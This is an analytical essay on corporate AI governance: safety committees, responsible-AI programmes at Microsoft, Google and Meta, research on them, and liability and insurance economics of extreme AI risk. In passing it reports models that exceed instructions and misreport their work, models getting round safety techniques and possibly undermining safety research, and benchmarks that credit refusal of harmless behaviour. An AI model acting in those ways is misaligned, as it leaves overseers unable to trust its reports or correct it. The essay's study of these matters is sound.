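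A safety committee matters most when the chief executive wants to launch and the evidence is doubtful, and there is no public example of one prevailing in that situation. Defenders of the companies can reply that a veto should be a last resort, and that the system has worked if the chief executive listens to the safety team and waits, without the committee having to vote. That is a fair point, and it may describe much of 2026.

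Most of the pauses were fairly cheap. OpenAI went on selling its existing models during both training pauses, and Anthropic could still sell its older models while it restricted Mythos. None of these cases comes close to the much harder test of a long delay to a company's main product while it was losing customers and running short of money.

### Vetoes that nobody can see

In late 2025, Zico Kolter, the SSC's chair, would not tell O'Brien whether the committee had ever blocked a release. The public evidence does not show whether it had stopped any launches by then.

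There are decent reasons for secrecy. Managers may speak more frankly to a committee that won't repeat what they say, and announcing that a model failed a particular test could show attackers where to look for weaknesses. A chief executive can also accept a delay more easily if nobody outside knows he lost the argument. But secrecy also protects a committee that approves everything, whose members need not fear public failure unless something goes badly wrong.

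Proposals that managers drop because they expect a veto are even harder to count. Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, has twelve models it could launch in a year. Its managers know that the safety committee would reject three, so they never propose them, and the committee approves the other nine. A rival has only nine models, and its committee approves whatever it receives. Both companies can truthfully report nine approvals and no vetoes, although only Harrow's committee kept three dangerous models off the market. A minor change made early, such as an extra month of tests in the original schedule, would be harder still to notice.

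Even a visible delay may have little to do with safety. A model that exceeds its instructions and misreports its work is a bad product as well as a dangerous one, and OpenAI might have held back GPT-6.1 Astra for commercial reasons alone. Anthropic may have found it convenient to restrict Mythos if the model was expensive to run. A developer can even gain from saying that a model is too dangerous to sell, because customers take that to mean it is powerful. Critics suspected OpenAI of this in 2019, when it withheld the full version of its language model GPT-2, which it released later that year. A company can have these motives and still be concerned about safety, so proof that it gained from waiting doesn't show that it would have launched the model without that gain.

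The way cases become public also distorts the comparison between the earlier years and 2026. Staff, former staff and journalists exposed all four cases in which speed won, while companies announced or confirmed every case in which safety won. Employees have more reason to go to the press when they lose an argument, and companies have more reason to publicise decisions that favoured safety. Some of the change since 2025 may reflect what companies chose to announce, and launches that went ahead over objections in 2026 may take years to become public, as the test in India did.

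OpenAI could make its Safety and Security Committee easier to judge without publishing the minutes. Its *Update on safety and security practices* already discloses one review, in which the committee and the full board examined the safety assessment for the 2024 release of o1, an earlier model. OpenAI did not say whether the review changed anything. It could publish each year how many releases the committee had reviewed, how many it had delayed, and how many releases managers had changed after its questions. Those figures would tell outsiders a good deal about the committee while revealing very little that could help an attacker.

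## What do responsible-AI programmes do, and what have studies of them found?

Responsible-AI programmes at large technology companies cover many more products than the safety committees of frontier developers, which consider a few major releases a year. The programmes are also older, and researchers have interviewed many of the people who work in them, so there is better evidence of how much influence they have.

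### One product's route through Microsoft

Microsoft has published more about its programme than most companies have. Its six principles are fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. These are too general to settle many practical questions, so in June 2022 Microsoft published the second version of its Responsible AI Standard, which turns them into 17 goals with requirements for product teams.

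Suppose a team at Microsoft wants to sell employers a tool that ranks job applications. The team first writes an impact assessment describing who would use the tool, whom it would affect and what could go wrong. Reviewers must approve the assessment before development starts, and the team must update it at least once a year and before each new release stage.

The tool could affect who gets a job, so it counts as a "sensitive use". Microsoft applies this label to systems that could affect people's legal position or life opportunities, injure them physically or psychologically, or threaten their human rights. The team must report the tool to the company's Office of Responsible AI, which can add conditions beyond those in the Standard and send the hardest cases to senior executives. Microsoft's 2024 transparency report records about 900 sensitive-use cases since 2019, almost 300 of them in 2023.

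The team then tests the tool for bias. It runs 1,000 applications from men and 1,000 from equally qualified women, and the tool shortlists 300 of the men and 210 of the women. A woman's chance of being shortlisted is 70% of a man's. American employment regulators have long treated anything below 80% as a warning sign, but Microsoft's Standard sets no such threshold. It requires the team to minimise the disparity, write down its own criteria for release and explain any difference that remains. If the team retrained the model until it shortlisted 240 women, the ratio would reach 80%, but the team would still have to explain why the tool shortlisted 60 fewer women than men.

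If the tool also writes rejection letters, specialists will try to make it produce insults or reveal other applicants' data. The team must also document for customers what the tool can't do, such as assess applications in languages nobody tested. Responsible-AI staff in Microsoft's product groups can help with all this.

The review has become more centralised since 2022. According to Microsoft's 2025 transparency report, teams now enter their evidence in an internal workflow tool, and reviewers check it before deployment. Specialists give hands-on advice in riskier cases, most of which involve generative AI. (The most capable models have separate arrangements, which included the Deployment Safety Board that Microsoft bypassed in India.)

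This process is demanding as written, but its effect on the hiring tool depends on whether the reviewers can get another month of work when the product manager has a launch date to meet.

### What staff told researchers in the early years

Technology companies began hiring people to take charge of ethics in the late 2010s. For *Owning Ethics*, Metcalf, Moss and boyd (2019) interviewed 17 people who had this job or had made it their personal mission, and called them "ethics owners". Nearly all said outside pressure was a main reason their roles existed. Companies had hired them in response to scandals such as Cambridge Analytica's use of Facebook data in elections.

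Ethics owners were supposed to question how the industry worked, but they had to do so in terms the industry accepted. Their colleagues tended to believe that technology can solve social problems, that talented engineers are the best people to solve them, and that the market rewards the best solutions. An ethics owner would therefore find it much easier to propose a checklist or a bias-testing tool than to argue that the company should give up a profitable product. One interviewee said that ethics "never makes you money" but can save a company a lot of it.

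Much of the work was also unofficial. For *Where Responsible AI meets Reality* (2020), Rakova, Yang and colleagues interviewed 26 people at 19 organisations in late 2019. Eleven of them did their responsible-AI work outside their official jobs, and 14 worked alone. Most commonly, their organisations acted only when the press or regulators forced them to. Some interviewees got managers' attention by asking what would happen if ProPublica, an investigative news organisation, found out about a problem. A few organisations had started to review systems before anything went wrong.

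By 2022 people with official titles did more of this work, but they still had little authority. For *Walking the Walk of AI Ethics*, Ali, Christin and colleagues (2023) interviewed 25 people, most of whom worked or had worked on responsible AI at technology companies. The interviewees said that colleagues were usually friendly and willing to help in principle. But product managers controlled the time and money, senior leaders set the launch dates, and teams often asked for an ethics review only after they had trained the model. At such a company, a reviewer who found the gap in the hiring tool could ask the product manager to retrain it, but the product manager could agree that this was important and still launch the tool without retraining it.

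Some managers didn't see the need for a review. A director at a large technology company told Ali and colleagues that he had never had to consult the company's fairness team, because each product team had its own standards and the company was well managed. But academics had publicly criticised his part of the company several times for racial bias in its algorithms.

The companies' reliance on numbers made things worse. They could easily count revenue, clicks and monthly users, but not harms that hadn't happened. One intern had to look for proof that a platform would lose more money by leaving a feature alone than by slowing it down, and he never saw evidence that strong. Engineers who wanted to make their models fairer asked whether to aim for 80% or 85%, and often nobody could tell them.

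Frequent reorganisations also broke up the relationships on which these workers relied. The same intern had three bosses in three months.

Some workers found ways around these problems. One avoided the words "fairness" and "ethics" and offered instead to help teams make a better product. This approach is sensible when a fairer product is also a better one. Speech-recognition software that misunderstands Black customers, for example, is a worse product. But a worker who relies on this approach has very little to say about a harmful product that customers like.

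These were small studies of people who agreed to talk, and frustrated staff may have been more willing to do so. But some of the worst stories may also be missing, because Ali and colleagues contacted more than 150 people and many declined because of non-disclosure agreements or advice from company lawyers. The interviews don't show how often companies ignored advice. They are better evidence of why it happened, since people in different jobs at different companies described much the same obstacles.

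### What newer research changes

Responsible-AI work is no longer typically done by unpaid volunteers, at least at the companies that researchers can reach. Deng, Balayn and colleagues (2026), in *What We Know about Responsible AI Practices in Industry*, reviewed 161 studies, published up to August 2025, of people who work on AI in industry. The earlier studies mostly describe improvised work by individual advocates, while those from 2023 onwards more often describe specialist jobs, established procedures for fairness testing and routine documentation. Some employees' performance targets now include keeping good records of how a model behaves.

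Staff also seem to take the subject more seriously. One researcher in the review interviewed 26 practitioners in 2020 and went back to the same people in 2023, when they described a broad shift towards treating AI ethics as important. Following the same people is more convincing than comparing two different groups, although it still relies on self-reports.

But Deng and colleagues found that many of the old complaints remained. Practitioners still lacked training, organisational support was uneven, and general-purpose tools often didn't suit a particular product. Staff struggled to keep documentation up to date when models changed quickly, and some worried that documentation was becoming a form-filling exercise. Five of the review's nine authors work at Microsoft Research, so they have some interest in reporting progress, but they don't play down the problems.

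The studies provide much less evidence about results. Of the 161 studies, 106 used interviews and only two ran controlled experiments. They can show that more teams test for bias, but not how much less biased the products are. About 80% of the studies included participants from the United States, and only nine included anyone from Asia.

Outside the technology industry, many companies have hardly started on responsible AI. The Thomson Reuters Foundation's *Responsible AI in Practice* (2026) draws on data from almost 3,000 companies in 11 sectors. According to Portfolio Adviser's *Boards talking AI but not governing it*, 40% reported that their board or a board committee oversaw AI, but only 31% could show a team or other resource dedicated to governing it. Disclosure is voluntary, so some of the rest may have had a team and not reported it.

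A survey by BCG, a consulting firm, found that about 30% of companies were pursuing a systematic programme with monitoring, tools and changes to how people work. Nearly a quarter were prioritising fast rollouts and relying on basics such as policies and training. BCG advises companies on these matters, so it benefits if they think they are behind, but its figure for systematic programmes is close to the foundation's.

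### How much responsible-AI research do companies publish?

Counting research papers is a way to check companies' claims without relying on interviews. Ahmed and colleagues did this in *The Narrow Depth and Breadth of Corporate Responsible AI Research* (2024), using data up to 2022. Of 519 firms that published AI research, only about 179 (34.5%) had published anything on responsible AI. Even the leading AI firms published significantly less responsible-AI research than leading universities did, and companies' patents rarely built on such research.

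Many firms have published responsible-AI principles. Ahmed and Jia (2024), in *Human Capital's Role in Corporate Adoption of Socially Responsible Practices*, collected data on the principles of more than 8,700 firms and argued that competition for talent pushes technology companies to adopt them. AI scientists tend to favour responsible practices, and they have some power over their employers because companies want to hire them. But a company can satisfy job applicants more easily by publishing principles on its website than by giving them the right to stop launches.

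The leading companies have also changed what they research. In *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (2025), Strauss, Moure and colleagues studied papers on generative AI published by five companies and six American universities between January 2020 and March 2025. About one in six company papers dealt with safety or reliability, compared with about one in eight university papers. But the companies increasingly concentrated on aligning and testing models before release, and their work on bias declined. Only 4% of company papers and 6% of university papers dealt with high-stakes matters such as persuasion, misinformation, medicine and finance.

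Strauss and colleagues worry that companies are neglecting the harm their products do once people use them. The concern is reasonable, but published papers are weak evidence of what a company does in practice. Microsoft could test a hiring tool every week without publishing the results, or publish a paper on fair hiring that its product teams never read. Companies also now keep more of their findings internal, so published work on bias may have fallen more than the work itself.

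### What happened to the teams at Google, Microsoft and Meta

Google published its AI principles in June 2018, after thousands of employees protested against a contract to help the Pentagon analyse drone footage. The principles listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violated international norms.

The outside AI council that Google set up the following March lasted nine days. One of its eight members was Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank. More than 2,000 employees signed a petition against her because of her positions on transgender rights and immigration. Another member resigned. Google closed the council before it had met, saying the council could not work as intended in the current environment. The company promised to find other ways of getting outside opinions.

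Google's dispute with Timnit Gebru did more lasting damage to its reputation. In 2020 Gebru, who led the company's Ethical AI team with Margaret Mitchell, wrote a paper with several others on the dangers of large language models, including bias and environmental harm. Managers told her to withdraw it or remove the names of Google's employees. She set conditions for doing so and said that if Google didn't meet them, she would agree a date to leave. Google ended her employment immediately.

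Gebru said Google had fired her, while Google said it had accepted her resignation. Jeff Dean, who ran the company's AI research, said the paper ignored relevant work and the authors had submitted it for internal review only a day before the deadline. Google also objected to an email in which Gebru criticised its treatment of women and minorities. The company dismissed Mitchell in February 2021, after she searched her work messages for evidence about Gebru's treatment. It said she had broken its code of conduct and security rules by moving confidential documents and employees' private data out of the company.

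Google may have had real grounds for complaint in both cases, but within three months it had lost both leaders of the team it employed to criticise its technology, after a dispute over a critical paper. Staff at other companies noticed, and many of the people Ali and colleagues interviewed mentioned Gebru when they discussed the personal risks of raising concerns.

Microsoft cut its Ethics and Society team from about 30 people to seven in a reorganisation in October 2022 and laid off those who remained in March 2023, according to the newsletter Platformer. The team had helped designers apply the company's principles to products. In a recording that Platformer obtained, a Microsoft executive told the team that the chief executive and the chief technology officer were pressing staff hard to get OpenAI's latest models to customers quickly.

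Microsoft kept its Office of Responsible AI and said it had increased the number of people working on responsible AI across its product teams. The layoffs were part of a company-wide cut of 10,000 jobs. But the programme lost people who could have told the hiring tool's designers how a fairness principle applied to a particular screen or button.

In November 2023 Meta broke up its Responsible AI team. Most members moved to the group that builds generative AI products, and others went to work on AI infrastructure. Meta said it would continue to invest in safe and responsible AI, and that the change would bring these staff closer to the products.

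There is a good argument for this kind of move, because many of the workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed wanted to join projects earlier. But someone who reports to the head of a product will find it harder to oppose its launch. A company could address this by placing reviewers in product teams while having a separate office decide their pay and promotion.

Google rewrote its AI principles in February 2025 and removed the list of applications it would not pursue. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, explained the change by citing a global competition for leadership in AI. They argued that democracies should lead in AI, and that companies and governments with shared values should work together on AI that supports national security, among other aims. The new principles still require human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles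 of international law and human rights.

The revision matters because employees can no longer object to work on a weapon by citing a ban. They now have to argue that the weapon's likely harms outweigh its benefits, and a manager can disagree in good faith.

### Products that companies changed or withdrew

Reviews have also stopped companies from making some sales. Microsoft's custom voice service can produce speech that sounds almost exactly like a particular person, which is useful to both broadcasters and fraudsters. After a sensitive-use review, Microsoft restricted the service to customers whose applications it had approved, limited how they could use it, and required evidence that the speaker had agreed to take part.

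Facial recognition is the best-documented case. In 2018 Joy Buolamwini, a researcher at MIT, and Timnit Gebru, then at Microsoft Research, tested commercial software that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. Microsoft's software misclassified 20.8% of darker-skinned women but no lighter-skinned men. When Buolamwini and Deborah Raji retested Microsoft's software after the results became public, its error rate for darker-skinned women had fallen to about 1.5%.

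That improvement came from outside pressure, but Microsoft also turned down business. In 2019 its president, Brad Smith, said that the company had refused to supply facial recognition to a Californian police force that wanted to scan the face of everyone officers stopped. Microsoft feared that the software would misidentify women and minorities too often. It agreed to supply a prison, where it thought the limited setting made mistakes less likely. In June 2020, during the protests over the murder of George Floyd, Microsoft said it would not sell the technology to American police departments until a national law governed its use.

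When Microsoft published the new Standard in 2022, it withdrew features meant to infer people's emotions, sex or age from their faces. It said experts disagreed about what emotions were and whether software could reliably read them from an expression. It also required customers to apply to use its remaining facial-recognition features, and gave existing customers a year to get approval.

Other companies have made similar decisions. Reuters reported in 2021 that Google's cloud business had refused to help a financial firm use AI to decide whom to lend to, because the AI might repeat racial and gender biases. Google had also blocked new features for analysing emotions, and IBM had rejected a client's request for an advanced facial-recognition system. A committee of executives or other senior staff had reviewed each proposal.

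These decisions benefited people who might have lost a loan or attracted police attention because of a faulty system, whatever the companies' motives were. Sceptics can say that the companies gave up little, since emotion recognition was a small product for Microsoft and companies were already under heavy public criticism over facial recognition. Metcalf and colleagues observed that companies rarely talk about the products they decided not to launch, so there are probably more successes than the public knows about.

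### What gives a programme influence?

Executive backing comes up most often in these studies. The workers whom Ali and colleagues interviewed needed senior leaders to provide time and money and to make early reviews compulsory. Without this support, they had to win over each product team separately. But backing can disappear when leaders' priorities change, as Microsoft's Ethics and Society team discovered when the company was hurrying to release OpenAI's models.

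Formal authority over launches should last longer. When Rakova and colleagues presented their early findings at a workshop, several groups recommended giving people at many levels, from individual employees to board members, a veto that commercial considerations could not override. Giving every employee a veto would probably bring a large company to a halt, but the groups had identified a real problem. In another survey, which Ali and colleagues cite, 80% of algorithm auditors said they had made recommendations that nobody carried out.

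Measurable goals help because companies already reward people for meeting them. One of Ali and colleagues' interviewees thought his work would have been completely different if the chief executive had made fairness one of the company's main targets. But some of Rakova and colleagues' interviewees thought a misleading measure was worse than none. The hiring tool, for example, could shortlist 80 women for every 100 men and still put nearly all the women at the bottom of the list, where employers never look.

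Regulation gives staff an argument that doesn't depend on profit or on a sympathetic boss. Deng and colleagues found four surveys that compared different concerns, and practitioners consistently ranked privacy first, which fits the strength of privacy law. European staff often said they had learned about the subject through the EU's data protection rules. But a law doesn't guarantee that a company will do the work well. Studies of finance, healthcare and recruitment found organisations that formally required fairness tests but rarely gave anyone the support or expertise to run them.

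None of this research compares similar companies with and without a particular condition, so it is mostly evidence of what staff believe would help. Microsoft's limits on facial recognition can't be traced to a single cause either, because its president had taken up the issue personally, reviewers could impose conditions, outside researchers had supplied embarrassing numbers, and legislators were considering new rules. A team with only one of those advantages might not have secured any limits.

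## Why might a responsible-AI programme leave extreme risk as it was?

Responsible-AI programmes have made some products fairer and kept others off the market. Someone can accept that and still doubt that the programmes make a catastrophe less likely. The doubt rests on four premises.

1. A for-profit firm pays for safety only as far as the spending pays the firm back.
2. Most of the cost of an extreme event would fall on people outside the firm.
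3. The programme's tests look for frequent harms from released products, whereas extreme risk is rare, hard to test for, and can arise during training or internal deployment.
4. The programme's staff cannot veto key decisions.

If the premises about money are right, a firm will spend far too little on preventing a catastrophe. Even a well-funded programme might fail to detect the danger, or detect it and be unable to act, if the premises about tests and vetoes are right. So refuting one premise isn't enough to show that the programmes reduce extreme risk. For example, giving reviewers a veto would achieve little if their tests missed the danger.

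### Does a firm pay for safety only while it is profitable?

Suppose a firm sells a hiring tool. Its first $2 million of bias testing saves it an expected $10 million in lawsuits and lost customers, the next $2 million saves it $3 million, and a third $2 million would save it only $1 million. If the firm cares only about profit, it will spend $4 million and stop, even if the third round of tests would have spared job applicants $5 million in lost wages. Firms that care only about profit may therefore do a lot of useful safety work, but we should expect them to stop too soon.

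Anthropic's filing for its stock-market listing shows the commercial pressure on a frontier developer to release models. The company warned investors that delaying or withholding a model could hurt its competitive position and customer relationships (EconoTimes, *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity*, 2026). Chakravorti (2026), a business dean at Tufts University, objects in *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors* that the filing covers how AI could harm shareholders but leaves out how Anthropic's products could harm everyone else. This omission is weak evidence about the company's priorities, because such filings exist to warn investors, and a much more selfless company would have written a similar one. Chakravorti also proposes a second document on risks to the public, which would have to state who checks the AI's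 work and whether they have the time, records and authority to overrule it.

The premise that companies prevent harm only when it is profitable seems right about how most firms usually behave, but it has exceptions. Programme staff at ordinary technology companies told researchers that they often had to make a business case for preventing harm. However, directors may legally spend much more on safety than they could prove was profitable, and OpenAI's directors must ignore stockholders' returns when they decide safety issues.

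### The cost that falls on everyone else

Suppose Harrow, the invented developer, has grown to be worth $1.5 trillion, about Anthropic's value at its offering price. Releasing its next model would earn $5 billion and carry a 0.1% chance of an event that does $100 trillion in harm. The expected harm is $100 billion, twenty times what Harrow would earn. But Harrow can't lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most 0.1% of $1.5 trillion, or $1.5 billion. On average, the release would leave its stockholders $3.5 billion better off.

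If Harrow's earnings are the only benefit, the release is good for society as long as the chance of disaster is below 1 in 20,000. It is good for stockholders as long as the chance is below 1 in 300. (Customers usually gain more from a product than the seller earns. If the total benefit were $50 billion, society's limit would rise to 1 in 2,000, which is still much stricter than the stockholders'.)

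The same gap distorts spending on safeguards. A safeguard that halved the risk would be worth $50 billion to society but only $750 million to Harrow, so a finance chief who looked only at Harrow's accounts would refuse to spend $2 billion building it.

This problem arises only when the harm exceeds the firm's value. If the worst outcome were $1 trillion of damage and courts made Harrow pay for all of it, Harrow and society would face the same expected loss. That helps to explain why ordinary incentives work better for a biased hiring tool, where the harm is smaller. Even then, some of the harm falls on others. Anthropic warned in its filing that a serious incident at any frontier developer could damage the whole industry's reputation, according to Mint's *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*. A careless company could therefore hurt its rivals as well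 as itself.

### Would liability or insurance change the answer?

Lawyers call a company "judgment-proof" when it could never pay for the harm it might do. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) points to strong evidence of this problem in environmental law. In one of the studies it cites, the economist Judson Boomhower examined a Texas insurance requirement that made it harder for oil and gas producers to escape liability through bankruptcy. Small producers' environmental records improved substantially afterwards.

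The table applies different rules to Harrow's release. It assumes that insurers charge exactly what they expect to pay out.

| Rule | Harrow's expected cost | Result of releasing |
|---|---|---|
| No liability, but a disaster destroys a third of Harrow's value through lost business | $0.5 billion | $4.5 billion gain |
| Full liability, no insurance | $1.5 billion | $3.5 billion gain |
| Full liability and $1 trillion of compulsory insurance | $2.5 billion | $2.5 billion gain |
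| Full liability and $4 trillion of compulsory insurance | $5.5 billion | $0.5 billion loss |
| An advance fee equal to the whole expected harm | $100 billion | $95 billion loss |

Insurance can work where liability fails because Harrow pays the premium before the launch, whether or not a disaster follows. The law has to require this insurance, since Harrow has no reason to insure against damages it could never pay. A good insurer would also charge less for a safer model. With $4 trillion of cover, the safeguard that halves the risk would save Harrow $2.75 billion, so the finance chief would approve its $2 billion cost. Harrow would then release the model at a small profit, though the expected harm to society would still be $50 billion.

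Nobody sells insurance on this scale. Harrow would need more than $3.5 trillion of cover before this release stopped being profitable. Munich Re's policy for errors by AI models covers at most $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*, so Harrow would need about 70,000 such policies. *The coverage gap* reports that Kevin Kalinich of the broker Aon said insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million or $500 million from one company. They are much more afraid of a fault in a widely used model that causes thousands of claims at once, because insurance depends on most customers not claiming at the same time.

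Many insurers are cutting back their cover for even ordinary AI claims. By mid-2026, they had filed 2,369 exclusions for generative AI across 49 American states, according to a count cited in Bloomberg Law's *What Anthropic’s IPO Reveals About AI and Insurance Exposures*. But a smaller policy can still help, since insurers often run simulated tests of a model before they cover it. Executives may also care about their own insurance. The investor David Sacks, a member of a White House task force on AI, suggested that an insurer could sometimes refuse to cover directors over a safety issue that staff had reported internally.

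Governments could fill the gap left by insurers. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024) recommends copying nuclear power. The developer alone would be liable for certain catastrophes, even if it had not been careless. The law would require it to carry insurance and would cap its liability well above what it could pay. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024) proposes the government as insurer of last resort, with fees that depend on risk. It concedes that no government could pay out after an existential catastrophe, but a fee charged in advance would still discourage a dangerous release. The fee is hard to set because nobody can yet measure the risk well enough. At a 0.1% risk it should be $100 billion, and at 0.001% it should be $1 billion, which Harrow would willingly pay.

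The law professor Gabriel Weil has suggested that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked something much worse. The Hugging Face breach would be an obvious candidate. If Harrow's release had a 10% chance of causing a smaller accident of this kind, damages of $1 trillion would make its expected payment equal to the full $100 billion, and Harrow could only just afford them. If the chance were only 1%, the damages would have to be $10 trillion, and Harrow would be judgment-proof again. Juries would also have to estimate how closely the small accident was related to the large one, which would be difficult.

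### Leaders who want to survive

Stockholders can lose only their money, but Harrow's chief executive might die in the disaster. Suppose a disaster would certainly kill her and she owns 1% of the company, which makes the release worth an expected $35 million to her. By going ahead, she would accept a 1 in 1,000 chance of death for money that hardly matters to someone with $15 billion. She would be sensible to refuse out of fear for her life, even though liability wouldn't have stopped her from going ahead.

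That only works if she believes the estimate and expects to be among the victims. If a pandemic had a 5% chance of killing her, her risk from the release would be 1 in 20,000, less than the average American's risk of dying on the roads in a year. She may also expect a rival to release a similar model anyway. Some people who take the danger very seriously still build these systems. Amodei has put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%, according to Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction, the Pentagon*. He thinks careful developers can lower it, and he may be right, but his case shows that wanting to survive doesn't settle whether to go ahead.

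### What do the programme's tests measure?

A firm can't count catastrophes the way it counts biased hiring decisions. Suppose Harrow has released 20 models without a catastrophe. The chance of that would be 98% if each model had carried a 0.1% risk, and still 82% if each had carried a 1% risk. Harrow therefore can't learn much from its record about which risk it has been running. Its staff have to test the models for something else, such as knowledge of pathogens, and infer the risk from the results.

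Many tests that developers report as safety tests measure little beyond how capable a model is. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the scores of 26 chat models on 12 tests of knowledge and reasoning into a single capability score, which accounted for about 71% of the variation between models. They then compared the models' ranking on that score with their ranking on each safety test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, zero means they are unrelated, and a negative figure means more capable models tend to do worse on the safety test.

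| What the test covers | Test | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising ethical norms | ETHICS | 82.2% |
| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81.2% |
| Giving answers people prefer | MT-Bench | 78.7% |
| Avoiding bias | Three tests | −37.3% to 33.2% |
| Resisting jailbreaks, prompts meant to defeat safeguards | Three tests | −42.8% to −28.4% |
| Not flattering the user | Sycophancy | −66.8% |
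| Lacking knowledge useful for weapons and cyberattacks | WMDP | −87.5% to −81.1% |

Ren and colleagues concluded that scores on around half of safety benchmarks rise with general capability. They use "safetywashing" to mean presenting better capability as better safety. A firm could train a larger model and announce that the model was more truthful and ethical than its predecessor, without saying how much more it knew about biological weapons.

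Scores on most of the bias tests were only weakly related to capability. A team that improves those scores has therefore probably achieved something that making the model bigger wouldn't have, but the improvement isn't evidence about extreme risk.

A property can also matter for safety even if it improves with capability. For example, a medical model should not repeat misconceptions. Ren and colleagues would reply that researchers should spend their time on problems that larger models won't fix. That is good advice for researchers, but it is less useful to a firm that has to sell this year's model. Their sample also included very small models as well as large ones, which may have strengthened the correlations. The pattern could be different among the best models of 2026.

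Later studies have raised doubts about tests for ordinary harms too. In *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026) ran 53 models on 56 benchmarks and found that tests of the same safety concept often ranked the models quite differently. BBQ-accuracy, for example, is supposed to measure bias, but its rankings were closer to those of reasoning tests than of other bias tests. It is often the only bias test that developers report when they release a commercial model.

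Tests of AI agents have similar problems. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) examined four of them. In one, a model judges whether records of an agent's behaviour are unsafe. A program that answered "unsafe" every time would score 0.69 out of 1, higher than five of the 21 models tested, all of which could tell safe from unsafe behaviour to some degree. Llama 3.1 8B, a small model, came first of 18 at not completing harmful tasks and last at recognising harmless behaviour. It may have done well on the harmful tasks partly because it couldn't finish them.

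Wang and colleagues also found that the link with capability depended on the scoring rule. Models' results on the behaviour records had a correlation of 0.71 with their results on a general-knowledge test under one rule, but only 0.16 under another. A firm that wanted to look safe could therefore choose its scoring rule as well as its tests.

None of this would catch a model that misbehaves during a long project inside the company. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) found that 68% of the benchmarks it surveyed relied on single exchanges with a model. Anthropic warned investors that its models write much of its code and increasingly do its safety research, so misbehaviour could undermine that work or the training of later models. Nolan reports that the models had also become better at getting round some safety techniques, and that the company's ability to measure their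 alignment "may decline as a result". A review that begins when a product team wants to launch would come too late to prevent such damage.

Frontier developers do run suitable tests for extreme risk, and some monitor their models during training, but they can't yet rely on those tests.

### Would a veto be enough?

Even at ordinary technology firms, reviewers sometimes have more power than the argument implies. At Microsoft and Google, for example, they restricted or blocked some sales. But these decisions were about uses of a technology and did not affect the training of the next model.

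At frontier developers, the people who can stop a model's release mostly work outside the responsible-AI programme. OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee can halt a release, and at Anthropic a release needs approval from the Responsible Scaling Officer. G42 is an exception, since its chief responsible AI officer sits on the board that oversees its frontier models.

Giving programme staff a similar veto would help most if they had reason to use it. Reviewers paid largely in Harrow stock benefit when the model launches, for the same reason Harrow does. Good reviewers may ignore this incentive, but a firm shouldn't rely on that when it could pay them in cash.

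### Could a programme make things worse?

A programme might raise extreme risk by making people feel safer than they are. Ren and colleagues list public relations among the causes of safetywashing, and say companies do it more when the public or regulators press them. Directors who see improving scores on a dashboard may stop asking about dangers the scores don't cover. The public seems harder to reassure. National Law Review's *Rogue AI* cites a Pew survey in which 59% of Americans had little or no confidence in companies to develop AI responsibly.

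Easier adoption is a more plausible danger, because making products acceptable to customers is part of a programme's job. Suppose Harrow's programme cuts the chance of catastrophe from each release by a third. If it also wins over so many cautious customers that Harrow releases twice as many models, the total risk goes up by a third. The extra revenue would also pay for larger training runs. But a firm that sells unreliable products may still train dangerous models with investors' money.

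Programmes could also delay regulation if legislators decide that companies are dealing with the problem themselves. There is no good measure of how often this happens, and programmes can instead strengthen the case for regulation. For example, Microsoft's refusal to sell facial recognition to American police gave supporters of a law a useful argument. The evidence isn't strong enough to say that responsible-AI programmes raise extreme risk overall, though a firm that uses its programme to argue against outside checks probably does raise it.

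### What can defenders of the programmes say?

Some responsible-AI work carries over directly to extreme risk, and the overlap is greatest in preventing misuse. People who know how to trick a model into writing insults can learn to trick it into giving instructions for a pathogen. A customer check that keeps fraudsters away from a voice-cloning service can also keep strangers away from a powerful biology tool. A filter that is easy to evade won't stop a stalker or a terrorist. Larger models don't automatically resist jailbreaks better, so someone has to do this work deliberately.

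Review habits carry over as well. A firm that already makes teams write down risks and wait for approval can add a question about dangerous capabilities much more easily than a firm with no process. At Microsoft, the chief responsible AI officer reviews changes to the framework for frontier models. But habits formed on products can also mislead, because a reviewer who is used to launching a product, watching for complaints and fixing faults has learned a method that can't work for a pandemic.

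Defenders can also point out that customers pay for reliability. The Bloomberg Law article calls responsible AI practices an important "first line of defense" for companies whose insurance may not cover an AI loss. An agent that exceeds its instructions is bad for business, so a developer that fixes this for its customers may also make a loss of control less likely. But customers have much less interest in preventing harm to strangers, and a drug company may even prefer a biology model that refuses fewer questions.

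### Present harm and extreme risk

Some critics reject judging these programmes by their effect on extreme risk. In March 2023, after an open letter called for a pause in training the most powerful models, Timnit Gebru, Margaret Mitchell and two of their co-authors replied that the letter focused on hypothetical dangers and neglected harm that companies were already doing, such as exploiting workers. Chakravorti keeps a register of 103 AI risks, drawn from investigations, court cases and other reports. His examples of people already harmed by AI include a Dutch resident wrongly flagged by a fraud algorithm and a Kenyan whose job was to label traumatic material.

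Kayser-Bril (2026) goes further in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy*, comparing AI companies with the cigarette makers who answered evidence of harm in the 1950s by calling for more research. He argues that AI companies escape regulation by flooding the debate with possible future risks. Some executives may well find the subject convenient, but a company can have a selfish reason to mention a real danger. Christiano, who holds no OpenAI equity, has also published a worrying estimate of the risk.

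The disagreement is largely about probability. Suppose a hiring tool is certain to cost applicants $100 million a year. An event that would do $100 trillion of harm is equally bad in expectation if its chance of happening that year is one in a million. At one in a thousand it is a thousand times worse, and at one in a billion it is a thousandth as bad. People who think the higher probabilities are guesswork can reasonably give priority to the applicants, whose losses they can see. People who find even one in 10,000 plausible will think extreme risk should obviously come first. Both groups can agree that the applicants deserve a fair tool regardless of extreme risk, and a firm worth $1.5 trillion can afford to work on both problems.

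### Which premises survive?

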